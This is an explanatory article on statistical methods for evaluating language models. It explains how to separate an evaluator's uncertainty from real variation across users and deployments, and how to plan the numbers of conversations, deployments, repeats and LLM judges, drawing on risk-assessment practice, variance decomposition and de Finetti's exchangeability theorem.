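# Separating epistemic uncertainty about an AI model from variation across users and deployments

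## Uncertainty about a model and variation in what it does

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, test them before and after release, as do government institutes and independent researchers. In a test, or evaluation, they usually run the model through many tasks or conversations and count how often something goes wrong, such as a false answer, a leak of private data or an unauthorised action. The result is a failure rate, for example 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 2%.

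If a model fails in 2% of 2,000 test conversations, its true failure rate may still differ from 2%, because the evaluator saw only a small share of the conversations that users will have. The rate may also vary across users, with the model almost never failing for most of them and often failing for a few. Reading more conversations reduces the uncertainty about the true rate. It also shows the differences between users more clearly, but doesn't reduce them. Toxicologists and structural engineers had to separate uncertainty from variation long before language models existed, and evaluators of AI systems can learn a lot from them.

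### Three kinds of spread

*Epistemic uncertainty* is what the evaluator does not know about a model's behaviour but could learn from more or better evidence. *Variability* is the real differences in behaviour between users, contexts or deployments, which remain however much the evaluator learns. A deployment is one product or setting in which a model runs, such as a bank's support chat, with its own instructions, tools and users. *Run-to-run noise* is the difference between a model's outputs when it is given the same input repeatedly in the same setting. It arises largely because a language model picks each piece of its output partly at random.

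Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analysed how the model Qwen-3.8-27b did on about 100 tasks in each of five simulated business settings. Its average success rate was 64.0% in retail and 45.7% in consulting, with the other three settings in between. An 18-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, even between the highest and lowest of five settings, so most of it is probably variability, meaning that the model really does better in some settings than in others. The standard errors measure the epistemic uncertainty, showing how far each estimate tends to be from the true value by chance. They were 3 or 4 points per setting, and more tasks would reduce them.

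*DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on visual counting, reports run-to-run noise from three runs of every model under each condition, all on the same frozen set of questions. The standard deviation of the three scores ranged from 0.19 percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one condition, to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Three runs are too few to estimate any one of these standard deviations precisely, so the paper pools them all into a single figure of 0.70 points. It treats two single runs as different only if their scores are at least 1.93 points apart.

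### The distance to the moon

The best-known illustration of what goes wrong when people confuse uncertainty with variability comes from *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a National Research Council report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates the dangers of pollutants. The report uses the distance from the earth to the moon as its example. For most of history that distance was uncertain because it was hard to measure. It also varies, from 221,460 to 252,710 miles by the Council's figures, because the moon's orbit is an ellipse.

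Astronomers with a handful of scattered readings could go wrong in several ways. They could mistake the scatter for measurement error and try to repair instruments that worked. They could accept that the distance changes but conclude that it changes at random, and so miss an orbit they might have predicted. Or they could correct a few readings for measurement error, assume those were enough, and publish a wrong distance. The Council thought this last mistake was probably the most relevant to health risk assessment, where it produces an estimate that is wrong for part of the population and perhaps for the average too.

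AI evaluators can make the same mistakes. Someone who finds no failures in one product and 11% in another may suspect the test when the products really differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend by asking the same question many times, warns of an error close to that of the random orbit. When a developer replaces a model version, or the answers drift over time, a snapshot of the data looks noisy although the change is systematic. Evaluators trust too few readings whenever they test a model in one or two settings and report the result as the model's overall failure rate.

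The question "How far away is the moon?" has no simple, correct answer. An astronomer can give the range of distances or narrow the question, for instance to the distance at the moon's closest approach. The Council added that an average might satisfy a layperson but would have been useless, or even dangerous, to NASA in planning an Apollo mission. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter in the Council's later report *Science and Decisions*, states that more study can reduce uncertainty but usually cannot reduce variability, only characterise it better.

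### Ten deployments, two patterns

In this example, an evaluator samples 200 conversations from each of ten deployments of one model and counts the failures. The figures are invented, and Set A and Set B are two possible outcomes.

| Deployment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 40 |
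| Set B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 40 |

Both sets have 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 2%. In Set A, failure rates range from 0.5% to 3.5%, about the spread that chance alone would produce if every deployment had a true rate of 2%. In Set B, deployment 10 has a failure rate of 11% and accounts for 22 of the 40 failures, and deployment 9 accounts for another 8.

An evaluator who sees Set A has no good reason to single out any deployment. If a 2% failure rate is too high, the remedy is probably to train the model further or add a safeguard to every deployment. An evaluator who sees Set B would immediately investigate deployment 10 by reading its failed conversations and comparing its instructions and tools with those of the other deployments, and might ask the operator to suspend it. Retraining the model for everyone would be slow and possibly pointless, since eight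 of the ten deployments already fail in 1.5% of conversations or fewer.

No deployment in Set B has an observed rate equal to the 2% average. The National Research Council warned about this kind of average. If men and women respond very differently to an exposure, it noted, a decision suited to the "average person" midway between them may suit neither. An average is enough when only the total matters, as when a company wants to know how many complaints its staff will have to handle. The Council listed four ways of dealing with variability: ignore it, split the population into more uniform groups, use the average, or use an extreme value. It argued that all four are precarious unless someone has measured the spread or at least roughly modelled it.

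### The law of total variance

Probability theory has an exact rule for the split. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance holds that the variance of an outcome equals the average variance within units plus the variance of the units' own averages, where a unit is whatever groups the data. Let Y be the outcome of one conversation (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and θ the true failure rate of the deployment it comes from. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance,

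Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

E[Var(Y | θ)] is the average variance within a deployment, and Var(E[Y | θ]) is the variance of the true rates across deployments.

A small example from Milletarì and Kundu illustrates the formula. An agent gets one task three quarters of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The rest of the time it gets another task and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its average success rate is 0.35. The variance within each task is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the average within-task variance is also 0.16. The two success probabilities lie 0.15 below and 0.45 above the mean, which gives a between-task variance of 0.0675. The within-task and between-task variances add up to 0.2275, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.35.

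When the units are tasks and the evaluator repeats each one, as here, the part within units is all run-to-run noise. When the units are deployments, it also includes differences between the conversations in a deployment. To separate those differences from noise, the evaluator has to run the same conversation more than once. This is unusually easy with language models. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a person cannot completely forget an earlier attempt at a question, whereas a model can start afresh any number of times. Wang applied the same formula to test questions and found that, in comparisons of two models on the same questions, the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the part due to the choice of questions. Wang calls both parts "noise", which makes sense for ranking models, but the differences between units are useful information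 for someone who wants to know where a model fails.

The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. Sets A and B therefore have the same total variance, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 per conversation, and no analysis of the pooled 40 in 2,000 could tell them apart. Working out how much of that variance is within deployments and how much is between them requires the counts for each deployment. A rough check is to compare the variance of the ten counts with 3.9, the variance chance alone would produce if every deployment had a 2% rate. The variance of the counts is 3.3 in Set A and 45 in Set B.

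Epistemic uncertainty is not in the formula. Both terms describe what the model does, and they would keep their values if the evaluator knew everything about it. The evaluator doesn't know the terms or the average, and has to estimate them all from limited data. Milletarì and Kundu work out that, for an average over tasks, repeating the same tasks shrinks only the part of the error that comes from noise, while testing more tasks shrinks both parts.

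A hierarchical statistical model gives each unit, such as a user or deployment, its own failure rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution. The evaluator estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the same data. The result is separate estimates of how much the units differ and how uncertain each unit's rate remains. This requires the units to be exchangeable, which roughly means that the evaluator knows nothing beforehand that distinguishes one from the others.

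### The evaluator's uncertainty and the model's

In the machine-learning literature, "epistemic uncertainty" usually refers to a model's lack of knowledge, not to people's lack of knowledge about the model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the traditional definition as uncertainty "due to the model not knowing something". *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a given query. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), the sign of epistemic uncertainty is that a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers when a question is too hard for it. The usual counterpart is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more information cannot remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of asking a language model for the probability that a fair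 coin lands heads. No further training data would justify a better prediction than 50%.

An evaluator can be confident about how a model behaves when the model itself is uncertain, and vice versa. Suppose a model gives each of two answers to a medical question half the time, so it is as unsure between them as it could be. An evaluator who has asked the question 10,000 times still knows the split to within about one percentage point. If a new model gives every answer with near-total confidence but the evaluator has checked only five of them, the evaluator knows very little about how often the model is wrong.

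Even within machine learning, "epistemic uncertainty" has no settled meaning. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner left after training with two candidate theories, one on which an event is certain and another on which it is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining candidates would call this the maximum, while those who define it by the number of candidates left would call it close to none. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such conflicts to researchers using two terms for many distinct concepts. A model's own confidence may help predict where it will fail, but it cannot replace a statement of how much evidence the evaluator has.

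### A border that moves with knowledge

As an evaluator learns more about a model, the variation in what it does remains, but less of it looks like unexplained scatter. In the classic discussion, from structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the person modeling a problem sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. On this view, the label depends on what the analyst can find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a coin toss, which normally counts as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR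 Blogposts, applies the argument to a chatbot that receives an unclear request. The uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while the chatbot can still ask the user a follow-up question. Once it stops asking, the remaining uncertainty counts as irreducible, though that changes if it finds another question to ask.

Similarly, suppose the evaluator's records showed that deployments 9 and 10 in Set B were the only two in which the model could look up customer accounts. Those two had 30 failures in 400 conversations (7.5%), while the other eight had 10 in 1,600 (about 0.6%). The differences between deployments are as large as before, but a recorded characteristic now accounts for much of them. The evaluator would no longer expect a 2% failure rate in an eleventh deployment if told that the model could look up accounts there.

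Language can play the same role. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) divides the variance in a model's scores on multilingual tests into variance between languages and variance within each language. An evaluator who didn't record the language of each conversation would see the variance between languages as random scatter.

Explanations found after the fact deserve some suspicion, though. If exactly two of ten deployments have some feature, the chance that they are the two worst by coincidence is 1 in 45. An evaluator who checks ten unrelated features of that kind has about a 1 in 5 chance of finding at least one that fits by coincidence.

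Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argue that the label matters because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. If the evaluator does not know how well the model itself resists manipulation, a bad result in one deployment is a reason to lower expectations for all ten, unless the fault is known to lie in that deployment's own instructions.

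## Choosing the quantity to estimate and planning the measurements

For Set B, the evaluator could report a failure rate of 2% with a standard error of either 0.31 or 1.06 percentage points. The smaller error is right for a statement about only those ten deployments, and the larger is right for a statement about all the deployments from which the ten came. It is best to choose between these statements before testing starts, because the choice affects whether to spend the budget on more conversations or more deployments.

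### Six target quantities

The *target quantity* is the number that an evaluation is meant to estimate. The simplest is the failure rate on a fixed test set, for example 500 prompts that a company runs on every new version of its model. Only run-to-run noise makes this rate uncertain, so with enough repeats the evaluator can know it almost exactly. If the 500 prompts are a sample of the tasks people bring to the model, the evaluator may instead want the average failure rate over all such tasks. This average is also uncertain because a different sample of prompts would give a different estimate, and repeating the same 500 doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The average over users is the same kind of quantity, except that the evaluator samples users instead of tasks.

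An operator usually cares most about the failure rate in its own deployment. In Set B, deployment 10 failed in 11% of its 200 conversations, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A hierarchical model can also use data from the other nine deployments to estimate this rate, through partial pooling. A company about to launch an eleventh product wants to know the rate in the next deployment. Its best single guess may be the 2% average, but the observed rates in Set B range from zero to 11%, so the guess could be badly wrong even if the average were known exactly.

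A regulator or an insurer might ask what share of deployments exceed some limit, say 3%. Counting the observed rates above 3% tends to mislead, because chance spreads observed rates more widely than true ones. Deployment 5 in Set A has an observed rate of 3.5%, so the count puts one deployment in ten over the limit, yet the ten results scatter no more than they would if every true rate were 2%. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) studies the general problem of estimating the distribution of biases across many coins when each coin gets only a few tosses. If the analyst takes the observed rates as that distribution, part of the error bound shrinks only with more tosses per coin, however many coins there are. Fitting a distribution that allows for the chance error does better.

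### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions that might have been in it. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, evaluates 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test).

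Many evaluators average the question scores and divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, the resulting confidence intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they count differences between questions as uncertainty, although the questions are fixed. The same intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question more times can narrow them. The narrowest intervals came from a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of hierarchical model for outcomes such as right or wrong, which needs more assumptions about the questions. All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy. Because valid intervals are narrower for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without a significant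 difference in generalized accuracy.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. Treating a model's 495 runs per prompt as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as it should be for estimating performance on those 99 problems. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to call.

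The NIST model also splits the variance in results into a part between questions and a part within them. A group of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. The second finding nearly follows from the first, because the two tasks, like Sets A and B, have the same average and therefore the same total variance, so the one with less variance within questions must have more between them. The split is still useful to someone trying to improve the models. On the table task, they would look for the particular questions the models get wrong, whereas on the logic task the same question often gets a right answer on one run and a wrong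 one on the next.

An evaluator can also mistake plenty of evidence about one question for evidence about the model. Some systems ask a model the same question repeatedly and stop once one answer has a statistically convincing majority. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) tested such a rule on Claude Haiku 4.5 with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Averaged over the problems, the answer chosen in a pilot run came up less than half the time. The rule still found a majority on 24% of the problems, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Those findings may well be right for the individual problems, but any one of them would be false as a claim about how consistently the model answers AIME problems in general.

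### Per user or per conversation

Suppose a product has 100 users. Ninety of them have 10 conversations each, with a failure rate of 1%. The other ten have 200 each, with a failure rate of 6%. The average failure rate over users is 1.5%. But the heavy users account for 2,000 of the 2,900 conversations and 120 of the 129 expected failures, so the rate per conversation is 4.4%.

Both figures are correct. A company deciding how many staff it needs to deal with failures should use 4.4%, while 1.5% describes the average customer's experience. Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus statement on such trials, distinguishes an average that gives every individual equal weight from one that gives every cluster equal weight. The two averages can differ when outcomes depend on cluster size, as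 they do here, where the heaviest users also see the most failures.

*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* warns that the usual hierarchical (mixed-effects) models can give biased estimates of both averages when cluster size is related to outcomes. Here the clusters are users, and the model weights each user by how precisely the data determine that user's rate. Heavy users therefore get more weight than light users, but less than in proportion to their number of conversations. In the example, a model with the correct variances would estimate about 2.9%, which is neither the rate per user nor the rate per conversation. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating a rate for each group of users and averaging those rates with weights that match the quantity being estimated.

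The number of conversations sampled from each deployment doesn't determine the right weights either. Set B has 200 conversations from every deployment, so its 2% failure rate weights all ten equally. If deployment 10 handled half of the real traffic and the other nine shared the rest evenly, the failure rate per real conversation would be about 6%.

### More conversations or more deployments

Take M deployments, or units of any other kind, with n conversations from each. Let μ be the average failure rate in the population from which the deployments come and θ the true rate in one of them. The observed rate p in that deployment differs from μ for two reasons:

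p − μ = (θ − μ) + (p − θ)

The first difference, θ − μ, arises because deployments really differ. Its variance is τ², where τ is the between-unit standard deviation. The second, p − θ, is chance error from seeing only n conversations. Its variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the average variance of a single outcome within a deployment. Whatever the true rate, the chance error averages zero, so the two differences are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over M independent deployments divides the sum by M:

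Var(mean) = (τ² + σ²/n) / M

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula from the law of total variance and stress that it treats the units as independent draws from a common population. Evaluators who choose their tasks deliberately, or choose related ones, may need a different formula. Repeating the measurements does not correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

In Set B the variance of the ten observed rates is 0.00113, which estimates τ² + σ²/n directly. Dividing by ten and taking the square root gives the standard error of 1.06 points. An analyst who ignores the grouping and treats all 2,000 conversations as independent gets 0.31. To see what a different plan would achieve, the evaluator needs the two parts separately. The average variance within deployments is about 0.0187, and dividing it by 200 gives 0.00009. That leaves about 0.00104 for τ², so τ is about 3.2 percentage points.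 The formula then gives the standard error for other ways of testing the same population:

| Deployments | Conversations in each | Total conversations | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.06 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.02 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.31 |

Unlimited conversations in the same ten deployments would barely reduce the standard error, but spreading the same 2,000 conversations over twice as many deployments would reduce it by about a quarter. Predicting the true rate in the next deployment is much harder than estimating the average, because averaging over deployments doesn't reduce τ's contribution to the prediction error. With the data in Set B, the standard error of that prediction is about 3.4 points.

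In Set A, by contrast, the grouping hardly changes the standard error, which is 0.29 points with the grouping and 0.31 without it. The estimate of τ² is slightly negative because the ten rates vary a little less than expected from chance alone. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero.

These calculations depend on τ, and an estimate of τ from only ten units can be very uncertain. Without deployment 10, the estimate in Set B would fall from 3.2 points to 1.0. An evaluator planning a second round of tests should therefore try the formula with several plausible values of τ and pick a plan that does reasonably well for all of them.

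Another way to see the effect is to ask how many independent conversations the clustered ones are worth. The share of the total variance that lies between units is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that, for estimating the population average, n observations from one unit are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In Set B ρ is about 0.053, so 200 conversations from one deployment are worth about 17 from 17 different deployments, and no number of them could be worth more than 19. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME, ρ was 0.48. However often the model answers one problem, the answers are worth little more than two answers to different problems.

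Differences between units are large in some real evaluations too. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on question answering in several languages. The standard deviation between languages ranged from about 5 to 12 points, while the average uncertainty within a language, from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, was at most about 1.5 points. A researcher estimating how such a model performs across languages in general would gain very little from longer tests in the same languages.

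### When a new unit is expensive

The last row of the table has the smallest standard error, but an evaluator can rarely get access to 2,000 deployments. Each new one may require a contract, a privacy review and days of engineering. Zhou and colleagues include such costs in the plan. If a new unit costs c_u and one observation costs c_o, the number of observations per unit that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

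n* = √(σ²c_u / (τ²c_o))

In Set B, σ²/τ² is about 18. If adding a deployment cost as much as running 100 conversations, the best plan would take about 42 conversations from each deployment. The 200 used in the example would be best only if adding a deployment cost about as much as 2,200 conversations.

The same researchers found little benefit in repeating their programming tests. On average across the models, about 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. They used a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, and repeats would probably help more at a higher one.

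An evaluator who knows the costs only roughly can still choose a sensible number of runs per problem, because missing the optimum widens the interval fairly little. In these tests, five runs per problem were the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one run. If problems cost ten times as much as that, using five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than under the best plan. If they cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

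So far every unit has had the same number of observations, which is simple but sometimes wasteful. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to divide a fixed number of model outputs between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it produced narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations when both methods used 1,100 outputs. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

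### Why one outcome per unit is too few

Taking one conversation from each of 2,000 deployments gives the best estimate of the average but no information about τ. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 conversations are failures. Every deployment might have a failure rate of 2%, or the model might always fail in 40 deployments and never in the other 1,960. In both cases, a randomly chosen deployment has a 2% chance of producing a failure in its one conversation, so both predict the same data. The same is true of every distribution of rates with an average of 2%.

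With two conversations from each of 1,000 deployments, the evaluator can distinguish the accounts. If every deployment fails 2% of the time, the evaluator should expect about 0.4 deployments with two failures. If the model always fails in 2% of deployments, about 20 will have two. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows more generally that with at least t yes-or-no outcomes per unit, an analyst can estimate the first t moments of the distribution of rates. The first moment is the average, and the first two together give the variance and hence τ. The average and variance are not enough to estimate the share of deployments above a limit, since distributions that share both can have quite different tails.

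Estimating the population average and estimating how much deployments differ call for different measurement plans. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that if the budget limits only the total number of answers, collecting one answer per question minimises the error in the population average, and a valid interval for that average does not require knowing τ. To estimate how much deployments differ, an evaluator has to give up some of that precision and observe at least some units more than once. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three runs per problem to estimate the variances, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

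Each repeat also has to be a new response from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to grade the same answers several times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats returned byte-identical responses because the service handling the requests had stored the first response and was returning copies. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the graders had no run-to-run noise. Anand found the problem because every logged response carried an identifier.

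### Nested and crossed designs

In the ten-deployment example, each conversation belongs to only one deployment, which statisticians call a *nested* design. In a *crossed* design, every deployment gets the same test material, such as 200 opening messages. Evaluations often combine the two. When several judges grade three answers to each of 50 questions, the answers are nested in questions, because each answer responds to only one question, while judges and questions are crossed.

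A nested sample of real traffic shows how often the model fails in each deployment, but not why deployment 10 does so badly. Its instructions may be poor, or its customers may ask harder questions than the other nine deployments' customers do. Sending the same 200 messages to all ten deployments separates these explanations. If deployment 10 still fails far more often, its instructions or tools are the likely cause. However, this test estimates a different quantity, which is how often each deployment fails on a common set of messages that its own users might never send. An evaluator with enough budget may want to estimate both quantities.

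Crossing makes comparisons between deployments more precise, since an unusually hard message is hard for all of them and mostly cancels out. It makes the overall average less precise. Let κ² be the variance of the messages' average difficulty, and ω² the variance within deployments that this difficulty does not explain. With M deployments and the same n messages in each, the variance of the overall average is

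τ²/M + κ²/n + ω²/(Mn)

Adding deployments does not reduce κ²/n, because they would all receive the same 200 messages. In a nested design, each deployment has its own new conversations, so the corresponding error shrinks as deployments are added.

Crossed designs can have more than two factors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven scales of teaching quality, using several prompting methods. Every model rated every transcript on every scale with every prompt, so Hardy and Kim could split the error in the ratings into parts due to the lesson, the scale, the model, the prompt and combinations of these.

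### Planning with generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed *generalizability theory* for such designs, at first to work out how many questions and examiners a fair exam needs. The researcher first runs a crossed pilot, called a G study, to estimate how much variance comes from each factor, such as questions or graders. In a D study, the researcher then uses those estimates to project the error of other designs and chooses one. The table of deployments and conversations above is a small D study.

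The method is particularly useful when an *LLM judge*, a second language model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models avoid harmful answers. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the grading prompt. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

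Messing then projected the error and cost of 360 designs. Compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of everything would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The main sources of variance can be completely different on other tests. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and therefore no judges, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the best use of the budget was to add questions. A small pilot to identify the main sources of variance costs little compared with planning the full study around the wrong ones.

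### What extra questions cannot fix

Anand's study, from September 2026, deals with comparisons between AI systems scored by LLM judges. He collected 350,000 judgments on questions from three public benchmarks and one set of his own. Some judges favour particular systems, beyond any general strictness or leniency. This is the *system-by-judge interaction*. When every judge scores every system on the same questions, the error variance in the comparison has four parts:

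A/(items) + B/(judges) + C/(items × judges) + D/(items × judges × repeats)

A measures how much systems differ in which items are hard for them, and B is the system-by-judge interaction. C covers a judge's preferences for a system on particular items, and D is what remains, including run-to-run noise in the judge. B is divided only by the number of judges, so with a single judge it stays the same size however many items the test has.

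How much this matters in practice depends on the size of B. Anand measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the conventional minimum. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge from a panel of six current models could reach at most 0.798, even with unlimited questions. Five judges could reach 0.8 with 30 questions. For the other three question sets, the single-judge limit was between 0.829 and 0.929, so one judge could be enough. Adding three judges to the panel, including one deliberately weak and one outdated, lowered the single-judge limit for MT-Bench to 0.600. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports which judges it covers.

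Changing the judges' task made more difference than adding judges. In a matched comparison using eight judges, MT-Bench needed 18 judges for a score of 0.8 with a general scale from 0 to 5, but only three with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the single-judge limit rose to about 0.99, though that estimate rests on only 11 systems. In these pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can correct for most of this effect by showing each pair in both orders.

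Anand's formula omits a judge's general strictness because a judge who is equally harsh on every system doesn't change the comparison between them. Strictness does affect an estimate of one model's failure rate. If the judge calls borderline answers failures, the rate goes up, and having the judge read more conversations doesn't correct it. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another's MT-Bench answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.39 when Llama 3.3 70B graded them and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

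Their remedy is to rotate the judges so that each grades the same number of outputs. If the target is the average verdict of the whole panel, the differences in strictness then cancel. This costs no more than using a single judge if all the judges charge the same. With five grades per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when one randomly chosen judge did all the grading, and in 20% when the judges rotated.

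Rotating judges and enlarging panels remove only errors on which judges differ. In Hardy and Kim's lesson ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with trained human observers. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the ratings' error, measured against how much the pupils learned, and combining the models worsened the match with pupils' learning. An evaluator can find errors that judges share only by comparing their verdicts with an outside standard, such as a sample of conversations graded by human experts.

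## Judging whether users and deployments are exchangeable

The formula for the standard error of an average over deployments treats them as independent draws from a common population, but evaluators can seldom sample deployments at random. They test the ones whose operators agreed to take part, or the ones that launched first, and then want to know what to expect from a new deployment. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, argue that statistical inference consists of this step from data on some units to a new unit. They justify the step by judging the new unit to be exchangeable with the old ones.

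### Exchangeable outcomes can be strongly correlated

Units are *exchangeable* in some outcome if relabelling them would not change the evaluator's joint probabilities for their outcomes. In symbols, n units with outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X_π(1) = x₁, …, X_π(n) = xₙ)

for all values x₁, …, xₙ and every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n. For two conversations, this means that "the first fails and the second doesn't" is exactly as probable as the reverse. A new unit is exchangeable with n old ones if all n + 1 are exchangeable together.

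Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 11%, and that the rate is the same for every user. Each conversation then has a 6% chance of failing. After one failure, the higher rate becomes much more plausible, and the chance that the next conversation fails rises to about 10%. The outcomes are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are dependent. If they were independent, the evaluator could learn nothing from them, and even after 200 failures in a row the forecast for the next conversation would still be 6%.

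The correlation can also be negative. If an operator reports that exactly one of ten deployments has a faulty filter but not which one, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being faulty, and the ten are exchangeable. Once the evaluator finds the fault in deployment 3, the chance for each of the others drops to zero.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what exchangeability implies for a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes that could continue without limit. If the sequence is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular run of n outcomes with s failures has probability

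∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ)

The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of that run if the outcomes are independent and each is a failure with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ. So an evaluator who judges conversations exchangeable must reason as if the conversations had a fixed but unknown failure rate θ, where F represents the evaluator's beliefs about θ. In the example above, F puts half its weight on 1% and half on 11%.

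The theorem also holds for outcomes other than yes or no. According to *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025), it covers any "Borel space", a class that includes practically every kind of data in applied science. An evaluator can therefore apply it to the deployments' failure rates. If those rates are exchangeable, they behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution, which is the population distribution of a hierarchical model. It's enough that the evaluator has no information that distinguishes the deployments and could imagine the list going on indefinitely, even if nobody drew them from a population.

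The theorem can fail for finite sequences, as the faulty filter shows. If exactly one in ten deployments has the fault, finding it in one rules it out in the others, so the covariance between two outcomes is negative. In a de Finetti mixture that covariance equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative, so no choice of F can reproduce "exactly one in ten". *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* shows that the theorem is still approximately true when the observed units are a small part of a long exchangeable sequence. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a deployment exceeds a 3% limit, the probabilities for k units out of n are within 4k/n of those from some mixture. For ten deployments out of 2,000, that is at most 2 percentage points for any event. If the company has only 12 deployments in all, the bound is useless, and the evaluator should treat the two untested ones as the remaining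 members of a finite population.

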